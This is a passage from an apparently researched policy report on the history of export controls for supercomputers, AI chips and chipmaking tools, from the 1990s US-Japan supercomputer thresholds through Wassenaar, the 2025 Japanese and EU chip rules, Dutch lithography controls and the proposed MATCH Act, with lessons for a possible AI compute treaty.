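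| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | Agreed with Japan |
| December 1993 | 1,500 Mtops | Agreed with Japan, in American rules from February 1994 |

Under the 1991 agreement, each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. There were five levels of safeguards, depending on the buyer's country. The United States and Japan applied none to each other, and very few to major allies such as Britain and France. Buyers in countries such as South Korea and Sweden needed a safeguards plan, and in a further group of countries the buyer's government also had to certify the arrangements. The two governments would generally refuse sales to restricted countries such as Iran, and any sale they allowed would be subject to every safeguard. The safeguards could include 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded what the computer was doing, and limits on who could use it. A coverage treaty might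 apply similar checks to AI data centres, including the leading states' own.

The two governments took about three months to agree on a level in 1991, from March to June, and about three months to do so again in the autumn of 1993. The CoCom computer talks had taken years. Two suppliers negotiating over one type of product could settle more quickly than a committee in which every member had a veto, but a newcomer could more easily undermine their agreement. By late 1990 several European firms seemed ready to enter the market without being bound by the rules, and the White House said in 1991 that the two countries would seek the cooperation of the new European suppliers.

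American industry influenced the 1993 increase in the supercomputer threshold. Workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, had begun to exceed the limit of 195 Mtops, so their makers had to follow the rules for supercomputers. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics early that year, an employee asked him to raise the limit. In September an interdepartmental report on promoting exports proposed 2,000 Mtops, but Japan agreed only to 1,500.

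The higher threshold would have freed Japanese machines from controls too, so a government that only wanted more sales would have welcomed it. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, an opinion article from Clinton's first term, describes a State Department memo that proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted an "acceptable" level. The article urged Japan to resist. Japan may have been worried about proliferation, since the two governments had justified their controls in 1991 on the grounds that supercomputers were used to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. Its motive may also have been commercial, because the machines just above the old limit included those of American workstation makers, who may have had more to gain from an increase than Japan's supercomputer makers.

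### The Stanford method: a floor and a ceiling

Before the next round of talks with Japan, in 1995, an American interagency group asked for a study of the arrangement. Goodman and colleagues tried to replace bargaining over a number with a method anyone could repeat. They reasoned that a threshold is justified only if some important military problems require powerful computers and some hostile countries have the skill to use them. In their view, it can work only if governments can control who gets the machines.

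The method first sets a floor, which is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot control or of the most powerful one that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. A computer is hard to control if it is small, if manufacturers sell it in large numbers through many dealers, or if a buyer can easily expand it. A threshold below the floor burdens exporters without keeping computers from anyone.

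To find the ceiling, Goodman and colleagues asked people who worked on military applications what the least powerful computer was that could do each job. The answer often depends on how quickly the job must be done. A code-breaking computer, for example, may be useless if it takes more than 24 hours to find a key. The ceiling is the lowest of these requirements that still lies above the floor. If the threshold were any higher, a hostile country could buy a computer powerful enough for at least one of the applications.

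A government can set the threshold near the floor to control every computer that can be controlled, or near the ceiling to free as many computers as possible. It can also go above the ceiling and give up control over a few military applications if the extra sales are large enough. The best place for a threshold is just above a performance level at which companies sell many computers and just below one that many military applications need, though there may be no such level.

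The range of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops mentioned earlier was the study's floor for mid-1995. One group of military research and development applications started at about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of operational uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. The threshold then in force, which the United States and Japan had agreed on only 18 months before, was 1,500 Mtops, about a third of the floor.

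The range between floor and ceiling was also narrowing. The study expected the floor to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Once the floor passed 7,000, no threshold could keep the first group of applications out of reach, so the ceiling would move up to the next group, at 10,000, which the floor would soon pass as well. Better software was also reducing the computing power that existing applications needed. Unless new applications appeared that needed much more powerful computers, a threshold would have nothing left to protect. Goodman and colleagues suspected that uncontrollable computers could already run most national security applications, or would be able to by the end of the decade.

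They recommended a new review at least every 12 months, noting that the government had tended to put reviews off until industry pressure built up. They also warned that manufacturers might turn from single powerful machines to common building blocks that buyers could combine, a problem that raising the threshold could not fix. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later defined a high-performance computer as a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers.

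The method still left room for interests to affect the decision, because someone had to judge which computers were uncontrollable. The Commerce Department funded the study, and computer companies supplied much of its data on products and markets. The GAO later found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusions about the floor.

A treaty could use the same method with different definitions. The floor would be the performance of chips too numerous for inspectors to track, and the ceiling would be the performance of the least powerful chip that a party could practically combine in large enough numbers to reach a forbidden amount of computing power. Sales by countries outside the treaty would affect this floor less if every major producer had joined. Combining chips would matter more than it did in 1995, since developers now train AI models on thousands of chips at once. The floor would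 still rise as consumer chips improved, so the parties would need to agree in advance on how to update the threshold.

### American country tiers

*Building on the Basics* became much of the basis for a new policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995, and for a renegotiated arrangement with Japan. From 1996 the United States sorted buyers into four tiers with different limits:

| Tier | Countries | Computers that firms could sell without a licence |
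|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most industrialised countries | All |
| 2 | Countries with mixed but generally low-risk records | Up to 10,000 Mtops |
| 3 | Russia, China and others | Up to 7,000 Mtops, for civilian buyers |
| 4 | States the US accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea | No high-performance computers |

The 7,000 limit matched the ceiling in the Stanford study, which forecast that the floor would pass that level within about two years. Tiers made it possible to relax the rules for most customers without setting one limit for all of them, which suited American exporters. They also fitted security concerns, which had shifted from one superpower to several smaller states. The buying countries did not negotiate their tiers, but in a treaty they would have to, and a state that received a stricter threshold than its rival could refuse to sign.

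The limits kept rising. CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), a follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, provided much of the basis for further changes in 1999. In January 2001 the government moved the tier 2 countries into tier 1, which freed them from their performance limit, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of its annual report on export controls. The government also raised the limit for tier 3.

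## Why the American AI chip threshold did not become a Wassenaar rule

CoCom closed in 1994. Two years later, most of its members joined Russia and several other states to found the Wassenaar Arrangement, which maintains the main international control list for goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States introduced its AI chip threshold outside that list in October 2022, and the list still has no equivalent. In 2025, Japan and the European Union each adopted a chip threshold. Both use total processing performance (TPP), as the American rule does, but they start at 6,000 instead of 4,800 and do not single out China.

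### How an item gets onto the list

Any member can propose a new entry. Technical specialists from the member governments examine it in an Experts Group, and the plenary then decides. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the plenary normally meets once a year, in December, and members decide by consensus. One objection therefore keeps an entry off the list. If the plenary agrees, each government still has to write the change into its own law and decides for itself which exports to allow.

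Adding a technology to the Wassenaar control list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. National lawmaking then adds to the delay. Changes that the plenary agreed in December 2024 took effect in the EU in November 2025 and in Japan in February 2026. The United States revised its AI chip threshold only a year after introducing it, so a threshold agreed through Wassenaar could be out of date before most members applied it.

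CoCom's unanimity rule let a single member keep an old, strict computer limit in place. AI chips were not on Wassenaar's list to begin with, so the same rule there lets a single member keep them off it. If a treaty also required consensus to change its threshold, the initial threshold would matter a great deal, because any member could block a later change.

China, the main target of the American rule, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and would have no say in a threshold set there. Taiwan cannot join because most members do not recognise it as a state, though it voluntarily applies similar controls, as do Singapore and Israel. A Wassenaar threshold would therefore bind the main designer of AI chips and the main suppliers of chipmaking tools, but not Taiwan, the main manufacturer.

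Wassenaar's founding document also contains a promise that CoCom never made: "This arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states." CSIS reads this as a ban on controls that target an individual country. The American rule is hard to reconcile with this promise, because it requires licences for particular groups of countries and the US government designed it to hold back China. The performance threshold alone is easier to reconcile, because Wassenaar's list describes goods, not destinations. Members could in principle list every chip above 4,800 TPP and let each government decide who may buy them.

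### What the list controls in computing

Wassenaar does have a threshold for computers. Since 2006 it has used adjusted peak performance, or APP, which replaced the Mtops measure of the 1990s. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which reproduces Wassenaar's list in EU law, defines APP as an adjusted peak rate of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. For a computer with n processors, the formula is:

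APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak 64-bit rate in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The limit for a computer began at 0.75 WT in 2006, reached 8 by 2014 and 29 by 2018, and is now 70.

APP suits the supercomputers that scientists use to simulate weapons or the weather, because small rounding errors can ruin a long simulation and 64-bit numbers keep those errors small. AI models can work with much lower precision, so developers train and run them mostly with 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. APP does not count operations on those numbers.

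Nvidia's figures show that the two measures can rank AI servers in opposite orders. The H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives at most 60 WT, so a single chip is under the limit. A server with eight of them is well over it, whichever weight applies. Nvidia then removed most of the 64-bit circuits from the B300 to make room for low-precision arithmetic. A server with eight B300s performs only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 9 WT at most, so it is under the limit even though its TPP is almost four times that of the H100 server.

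The list also has an entry for "neural network integrated circuits", which sets no performance level and could be read as covering AI chips. The European Commission evidently did not think this was enough, since its regulation adds a note under that entry directing readers to a new entry for chips of 6,000 TPP or more.

### Why Wassenaar did not adopt the threshold

The United States issued its rule on 7 October 2022, eight weeks before the Wassenaar Arrangement's first plenary in three years. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) attributes the gap since 2019 to the pandemic. The rule was already in force when the plenary met, so no vote there can explain it. American officials knew the risk of going first, and one told Reuters at the time that the controls would become less effective if other countries did not join. They may also have expected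 any proposal to Wassenaar to fail, because Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and could veto it.

Governments and researchers usually blame Russia for the difficulty of agreeing new Wassenaar controls. When the European Commission (2025) updated the EU list, it wrote that Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine had made agreement difficult. CSIS adds that Russia uses its membership to block proposals that could harm its own economy or security. Russia would have an obvious reason to block a threshold for AI chips, since it is one of the countries from which Western governments most want to withhold them.

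But members have continued to update the list despite Russia's veto. At the latest plenary with a published outcome, held in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no change to chips or computers. The chairs also reported updates to the list in 2023 and 2024. Russia's veto may still explain why members could not agree on particular technologies. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

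Wassenaar members keep their negotiations confidential, so it is not publicly known whether the United States ever proposed its AI chip threshold to the others. One indirect sign that they discussed something similar comes from the University of Liège (2025), which describes the EU's 2025 update as covering risks on which the export control groups could not agree unanimously but which EU states endorsed. That update includes the chip threshold of 6,000 TPP. If the description applies to every new item, someone had proposed a chip threshold at Wassenaar and at least one member had refused it. But the description is of the update as a whole and does not identify who proposed what.

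Another possible explanation is that allies lacked the legal powers to follow the United States. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* compares what each government can do:

| Jurisdiction | Add goods to its list without Wassenaar | Restrict named buyers | Control goods made abroad with its technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Yes, through member states | Only through sanctions | No |
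| Japan | Yes | Only over weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | No |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Yes | Yes, but more narrowly than the United States | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All these governments could have listed AI chips in 2022. EU states can control unlisted goods for public security reasons under Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, and Japan can use its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Netherlands and Japan used these powers in 2023 to control chipmaking tools. Weak legal powers therefore cannot explain why allies had no chip threshold, though they help explain why allies did not copy the whole American rule, with its restrictions on particular companies and its reach over foreign factories. CSIS found that no ally, with the partial exception of Taiwan, had controls on advanced chip production that applied to all of China.

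Commercial interest is a more complicated explanation. According to CSIS, European governments feared that controls naming China would provoke its leaders and endanger trade and investment, and they did not want controls that mainly benefited American firms. But few European or Japanese companies sell AI accelerators, so their governments had little to lose from a chip threshold itself. Industry did not oppose new controls outright either. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 German and European engineering companies, asked Wassenaar members to apply proposals discussed there even if Russia vetoed them. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said that small firms had difficulty following conflicting national rules.

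The American decision to act alone best explains why the threshold began outside Wassenaar, because it came before any plenary could have voted. Russia's veto made it harder to bring the threshold into Wassenaar later. Allied caution about China affected the form of the controls more than whether they existed. When Japan and the EU adopted a chip threshold, they did not name China.

### Equivalent controls outside Wassenaar

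Members that wanted to move faster considered a "Wassenaar minus one", meaning Wassenaar without Russia. They could not expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and a decision would need the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. Founding a new organisation was unattractive because many countries refer to the Wassenaar list in their own laws, and some members might have stayed in Wassenaar with Russia or belonged to neither group.

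Instead, governments began adopting the same controls in parallel. Between February and October 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, Norway and others updated their national lists, mainly for quantum computers and semiconductor technology. Norway explained that the controls would work only if as many countries as possible introduced them. In Japan, an advisory committee to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had already recommended in April 2024 that the country start controls early, together with allies and like-minded states, when political motives prevented consensus in the established groups. CISTEC, Japan's export control information centre, describes the recommendation in its 2025 commentary on that year's list changes, *２０２５年度定例のリスト改正等について*.

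On 6 September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave partner countries a reason to adopt controls equivalent to its own. It introduced a licence exception that let American companies send 24 technologies to countries with such controls without applying for a licence each time. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia had already introduced or announced equivalent controls and could benefit, though not every country qualified for all 24 technologies.

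The rule covered quantum computing, semiconductor manufacturing equipment, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a recent design that packs more computing power into a chip. It did not cover AI chips. The American AI chip threshold remained a separate, unilateral control, so a partner could not obtain this exception for AI chips by adopting a matching threshold.

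The method could still be useful for a treaty because it gives each government a direct benefit for adopting the common rule, and no member can veto another's decision to take part. But the United States alone judged whose controls were equivalent. A following state would be unlikely to accept a coverage rule on those terms, because the leading state could decide whether its rival was complying. The American government also kept a harsher option, which it used in December 2024 when it extended its foreign direct product rule to high-bandwidth memory sold from South Korea, with a possible exemption if South Korea introduced equivalent controls.

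### The Japanese and European thresholds of 6,000 TPP

Japan was the first of the two to act on AI chips. Its public consultation opened on 31 January 2025, as CISTEC's *２０２４年度定例のリスト改正等を含むパブリックコメントが開始* (2025) records, and the new entry took effect on 28 May, less than four months later. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), a set of slides on the amendments, gives the wording. A chip needed an export licence if it met both of these conditions:

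- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, counting traffic in both directions but leaving out volatile memory (working memory that loses its contents without power).
- It had a TPP of 6,000 or more.

According to METI's explanation, the entry applies to any chip that meets the conditions, which could include graphics, tensor and neural processors. METI does not mention quantum computing, so its wording does not support CISTEC's description of the entry as concerning chips for quantum computers.

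The first American rule, in 2022, had the same data transfer test as Japan's rule. Nvidia avoided it by selling Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. The United States replaced the test with one based on performance density in October 2023, 19 months before Japan adopted the original test.

Japan soon dropped it too. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) sets the old and new texts side by side. Since 14 February 2026 the entry has covered any chip with one or more digital processing units and a TPP of at least 6,000, however fast its connections are. METI calls this a change of wording and CISTEC calls it a relaxation, but neither description is quite right, because the change placed some chips under control and released others.

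Japan's rule now covers chips like the H800, which makes it stricter, but it no longer covers analogue processors, which compute with continuous signals. Japan also changed how it measures bit length. It used to count the longest input or output of an operation, and now it counts only the inputs. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and produces 32-bit results had a TPP of 9,600 under the old definition (300 × 32) and has a TPP of 2,400 under the new one (300 × 8).

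The EU set its threshold between the two Japanese versions. On 23 May 2025 all member states told the European Commission that they had accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". All member states except Cyprus belong to the Arrangement. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November. EU officials had wanted a single list because goods move freely inside the EU. If only some member states controlled a chip, an exporter could send it to one that did not and ship it out of the EU from there.

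The new items have numbers in the 500s to distinguish them from entries that Wassenaar agreed on. Most concern quantum computing, chipmaking tools and special materials. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a TPP of 6,000 or more. Entry 4A507 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such chips, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

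| Rule | Chips covered | Destinations |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 3A090 | TPP of 4,800 or more, or as little as 1,600 if performance density is high enough | Certain groups of countries, one of which includes China, and five named countries |
| Japan, May 2025 to February 2026 | TPP of 6,000 or more and data transfer of 600 gigabytes per second or more | No country named |
| Japan, since February 2026 | TPP of 6,000 or more | No country named |
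| EU, since November 2025 | TPP of 6,000 or more | Anywhere outside the EU |

The current Japanese and EU entries are almost identical, and Japan and the EU worked on them at the same time. METI opened its consultation on the new wording four days before the Commission adopted its regulation. CISTEC attributes the Japanese change to an agreement among allies and like-minded states, not to Wassenaar. Both texts use the American definition of TPP, including the multiply-accumulate step and the exclusion of sparse matrices.

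A mistake in the EU text also points to an American original. The regulation, as published in November 2025, gives two examples of its 6,000 threshold, 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first works out to 6,000, but the second works out to 4,800, the American threshold. METI corrected the second figure to 375 trillion in its version but left the number of multiply-accumulate steps beside it at the old value. The drafters seem to have adopted the American explanation and raised the threshold without reworking all the arithmetic.

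The Japanese and European threshold of 6,000 does not cover Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, but the lower American threshold does. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,000. Among the seven accelerators compared at the start, a threshold of 6,000 leaves out only Europa, made by the Dutch company Axelera, which also has a TPP of about 5,000. It covers a Japanese chip, Preferred Networks' MN-Core 2, by a small margin. Leaving out Europa would suit a government protecting its own industry, but there is no evidence that anyone chose 6,000 for this reason, and neither the recitals of the EU regulation nor METI's slides explain the choice.

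The Japanese and European rules are also easier to design around because they have no test for performance density. If a maker split the H100 into four chips, as in the earlier example, the American rule would still cover each of them, but the other two would not. The H20, at about 2,400 TPP, is well below the Japanese and European thresholds.

The rules differ most in where they apply. An exporter in Japan or the EU needs permission to send a covered chip to a friendly country as well as China, although the government can treat the applications differently. Allies could therefore adopt the same measure as the United States without publicly endorsing its policy towards China, but a shared threshold does not guarantee that they will refuse the same sales.

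Agreeing on 6,000 also required little of the governments involved. Companies in Japan and the EU design few chips above that level, and American rules already govern the re-export of many chips they import from the United States. A coverage rule with the same threshold would place a much greater burden on them, because it would also apply to the H100s in their own data centres.

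## Japan, the Netherlands and controls on chipmaking tools

Japan and the Netherlands have far more at stake in controls on chipmaking tools than in a chip threshold. Dutch and Japanese companies earn billions selling these tools to China, and after October 2022 the United States asked both governments to restrict those sales. The tools also help determine how good a following state's own chips can become, and therefore which thresholds would cover those chips.

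### Why the United States needed both governments

The American rules of October 2022 restricted tools as well as chips. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that they were meant to stop Chinese-owned factories from making processors of the 16-nanometre generation or better, along with comparably advanced memory. The rules listed 11 types of machine that are useful only for such chips, and officials would normally refuse licences to sell them to Chinese-owned companies. Many other machines can make both older and advanced chips, and American firms could still sell those to factories that made older chips but not to factories that made advanced ones. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC could therefore keep buying general-purpose machines for its 28-nanometre factories, but it could buy neither these nor the listed machines for its 14-nanometre factories.

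American firms dominate the market for tools for several steps in chipmaking, including deposition (adding thin layers of material to the wafer) and etching (cutting patterns into those layers). Dutch and Japanese firms dominate lithography, and in 2019 they sold more than 99% of its main machines, steppers and scanners. The Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and ASML and Japan's Nikon made nearly all the immersion machines, the next most advanced type. Japanese firms also led in the equipment that applies and develops the light-sensitive coating on a wafer.

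Washington also worried that foreign firms would replace the American tools it had just withdrawn. Dutch and Japanese companies had the skills to build rival machines, but competing with established American suppliers would have cost them billions for a small share of the market. With the Americans barred from China, a newcomer could have had the Chinese market to itself and used the profits to challenge American firms elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The second figure is a guess about machines that nobody had yet developed. Even if replacing the tools had taken much longer, American firms would have lost their Chinese sales and the controls would not have held China back for long.

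The United States acted before its allies partly because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could. It also wanted to show allies that it was willing to bear any costs it asked them to bear.

### The understanding of January 2023

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in late January 2023 and never published it. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because details remained open. CSIS thought the governments were keeping quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

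People who knew the terms confirmed to CSIS that Japan and the Netherlands would restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China and stop their firms from replacing the tools that American companies could no longer sell there. CSIS inferred the rest before either country had issued its rules. It expected the controls to start at immersion lithography, because the Dutch government had refused to license EUV machines for China since 2019. The leading Chinese lithography company, SMEE, was marketing less advanced "dry" machines, and its best model was still a prototype. Controls starting at immersion would therefore block the machines China could not make, but not the dry machines it was beginning to make. The leader in the worked example set its denial threshold for chips in the same way.

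The published rules confirmed CSIS's guess about immersion lithography. However, CSIS had expected the Netherlands to rely on Article 4 of the EU's export control regulation, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, and the Dutch government instead used the broader public security power in Article 9. CSIS had also expected Japan and the Netherlands to distinguish between Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories, as the United States does, but neither country wrote that distinction into its list.

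### The Japanese and Dutch rules

Japan announced its controls on 31 March 2023 and the Netherlands published its regulation in June. The table compares them with the American tool controls of October 2022.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Tools listed | 11 types | 23 types, for cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection | Immersion lithography, some deposition tools, and mask covers for EUV machines with the equipment to make them |
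| Unlisted tools | Banned for factories making advanced chips in China | No equivalent rule | No equivalent rule |
| Destinations | China | All, with simpler licences for trusted countries | All outside the EU |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies | Decided by buyer and destination | Case by case |
| After the sale | Limits on re-export and on servicing by Americans | No general limit on re-export | Licences for listed software and technology |

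Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its export controls, but CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that Japan's licensing rules are stricter for China than for friendlier buyers. An exporter can use one general licence for many shipments to destinations such as the United States, Taiwan and India. To sell to China, it needs at least a special licence tied to a named customer with whom it has a lasting business relationship, and it may need a separate licence for each sale.

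A published list of controlled tools shows little about how strictly a government applies it. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch authorities could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without announcing it. Two countries with identical lists could therefore refuse very different shares of export applications.

The largest gap was in unlisted tools. An American company could not sell even an ordinary etching machine to SMIC's 14-nanometre factories, but the Japanese and Dutch lists did not stop a competitor from selling one they did not cover. According to CSIS, Japanese law also did not cover Japanese engineers living abroad who worked for Chinese chipmakers, and closing that gap would have required amending the law. The United States already barred its own citizens from such work.

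None of the three governments required Chinese owners to return machines they had already bought. But a lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and repairs, so controls on servicing can reduce the value of an installed machine.

### Where the line for immersion lithography fell

The Wassenaar list already covered lithography machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or less. It calculates the smallest feature with this formula:

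smallest feature = K × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. The constant K represents the difficulty of the printing process, and the Wassenaar list sets it at 0.35. The result is 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so the control did not cover immersion machines.

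The Dutch regulation of 2023 kept the 45-nanometre limit but set K at 0.25. With that value, the same machine scores about 36 nanometres and falls under the rule. A dry machine, with an aperture of about 0.93, scores 52 nanometres and stays outside it. The drafters thus brought a whole class of machines under the rule by changing a constant in a technical note. Negotiators of a chip threshold could similarly change which chips it covers by altering the definition of TPP, for example by changing which bit length counts.

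The Dutch government then added a second condition, on overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with an earlier one. Chipmakers can print details finer than one exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times, but only if the exposures line up. The regulation covered machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less. ASML's NXT:2000i, at 1.4 nanometres, needed a licence, as did the newer 2050i and 2100i, but the slightly older NXT:1980i, at about 1.6 nanometres, did not.

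The United States accepted that line only until October 2023, when it added immersion machines with an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres to its own rules. It claimed control over any of these machines that contained American parts, however few, if they were going to a factory making advanced chips in China. The rule covered ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own licence requirement to those two models, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to export them.

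| ASML machines | Netherlands, September 2023 | United States, November 2023 | Netherlands, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Licence | Licence left to the Netherlands | Licence |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | Licence | Licence left to the Netherlands | Licence |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | No licence | American licence for advanced factories in China | Licence |
| Dry machines | No licence | No licence under the lithography entry | No licence |

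The Dutch government gave security as its reason for the change, though it may also have wanted to take back decisions about a Dutch product. The change brought the Dutch threshold to the existing American one, but the Dutch rule applied to exports to any country outside the EU, while the American rule applied only to certain factories.

### Stated reasons, sales and China's response

When the Dutch government announced its controls in March 2023, it said it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence on others and preserve the country's technological lead. Japan's government also said it wanted to prevent military use. It said it had no particular country in mind and, as CSIS records, was not aligning itself with the American measures. Given the talks in January, few observers believed that China was incidental to either decision. But the wording let each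 government defend the controls as its own policy and made it harder for China to complain of being singled out.

Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' sales to China rose at first. ASML earned about 14% of its revenue there in 2022, 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. China's share of revenue at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, rose from about a quarter before the controls to over 40% in the following year. Chinese factories were stockpiling and could still buy many of the machines used for older chips. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill sooner when other customers postponed theirs. The increase is therefore a poor measure of how many sales the controls prevented, but it helps explain why the companies could accept them.

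The Dutch government also let ASML ship some of the controlled machines until the end of 2023, though it withdrew part of one licence shortly before then. ASML's sales in China have since fallen. In 2025 they were €9.52 billion, or 29.1% of its revenue, and the company expects that share to be about 20% in 2026, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

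China protested against both countries' rules in 2023. Days after the Dutch regulation appeared, it announced that it would require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It has since been more conciliatory towards the Netherlands. Chen reports that when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing in November 2026, the two countries issued a joint declaration that stressed regular consultations on export controls. By then both had an interest in stopping an American bill.

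### The foreign direct product rule

The United States can pressure foreign toolmakers because it applies its export rules to some goods that have never entered the country. One of these rules covers a foreign machine if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The government can lower that share to zero, as it did for the NXT:1970i and 1980i.

The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can apply to a product with no American parts. It covers goods made directly from certain American software or technology, and goods from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of that technology. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. The rule applied because TSMC's factories depend on American tools. Almost all advanced chip factories need such tools, so the rule reaches most of the world's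 leading chips and many of the machines that contain them.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a version of the rule for chipmaking tools, exempting Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose own controls it considered adequate. Each exempt government kept the right to license its companies' exports, but knew that Washington could withdraw the exemption. It is not publicly known whether American negotiators threatened to impose such a rule before the understanding of January 2023. They did not need to make the threat explicit, because the TSMC case was recent and ASML makes light sources for its machines in California.

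A threat of this kind weakens if the United States carries it out too often, because foreign toolmakers would then have a reason to replace American parts and software. Replacing them could take many years for the most complex machines.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would turn this threat into a legal duty. Members of both American parties introduced it in the House and the Senate in April 2026. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the Commerce and State Departments would proceed as follows:

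1. Within 60 days of the law taking effect, they list the tools and Chinese factories it covers.
2. They ask each allied supplier country to stop sales of those tools to China, and to stop both sales and servicing at the listed factories.
3. Within 150 days, they certify for each ally either that it has adopted such controls or that diplomacy has failed. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is making verifiable progress.
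4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that country's tools, either directly or by restricting essential parts.

An ally could later escape the American controls by adopting policies with "the same practical effect". If the ally then weakened those policies, the Commerce Department would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days.

Under the bill, the United States would claim authority over foreign products with any American content, and over products containing chips presumed to have been made with American technology. This would cover all but a few modern machines.

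The Senate bill also replaces much of the detailed bargaining over parameters with a test of what China can make. A tool is covered if China and the other listed adversaries cannot meet 75% of their own demand for it with versions that chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use as the market leader's. This resembles the legal test of foreign availability, but it excludes what allies could supply, because the bill would control their exports too. The bill names all immersion lithography machines outright, so the overlay limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres would no longer matter.

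The Senate text also covers every factory owned by certain Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. SMIC's 28-nanometre factories would lose access to general-purpose machines, which the October 2022 rules had still allowed them to buy. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

A House committee considered a milder text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

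| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licensing policy | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| What exempts a tool | Adversaries can meet 75% of their demand with comparable tools | An adversary makes comparable tools "in high volume" |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The sponsors argue that current controls let China buy from allies what it cannot buy from the United States. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) describes the aim as stopping adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools that they cannot build themselves. It also promises a level playing field for American companies. The House text forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm American firms' technological lead over their allied competitors. The security and commercial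 arguments support the same policy here, since if a Japanese rival makes a sale to SMIC that an American toolmaker cannot, the American firm loses business and China still gets the tool.

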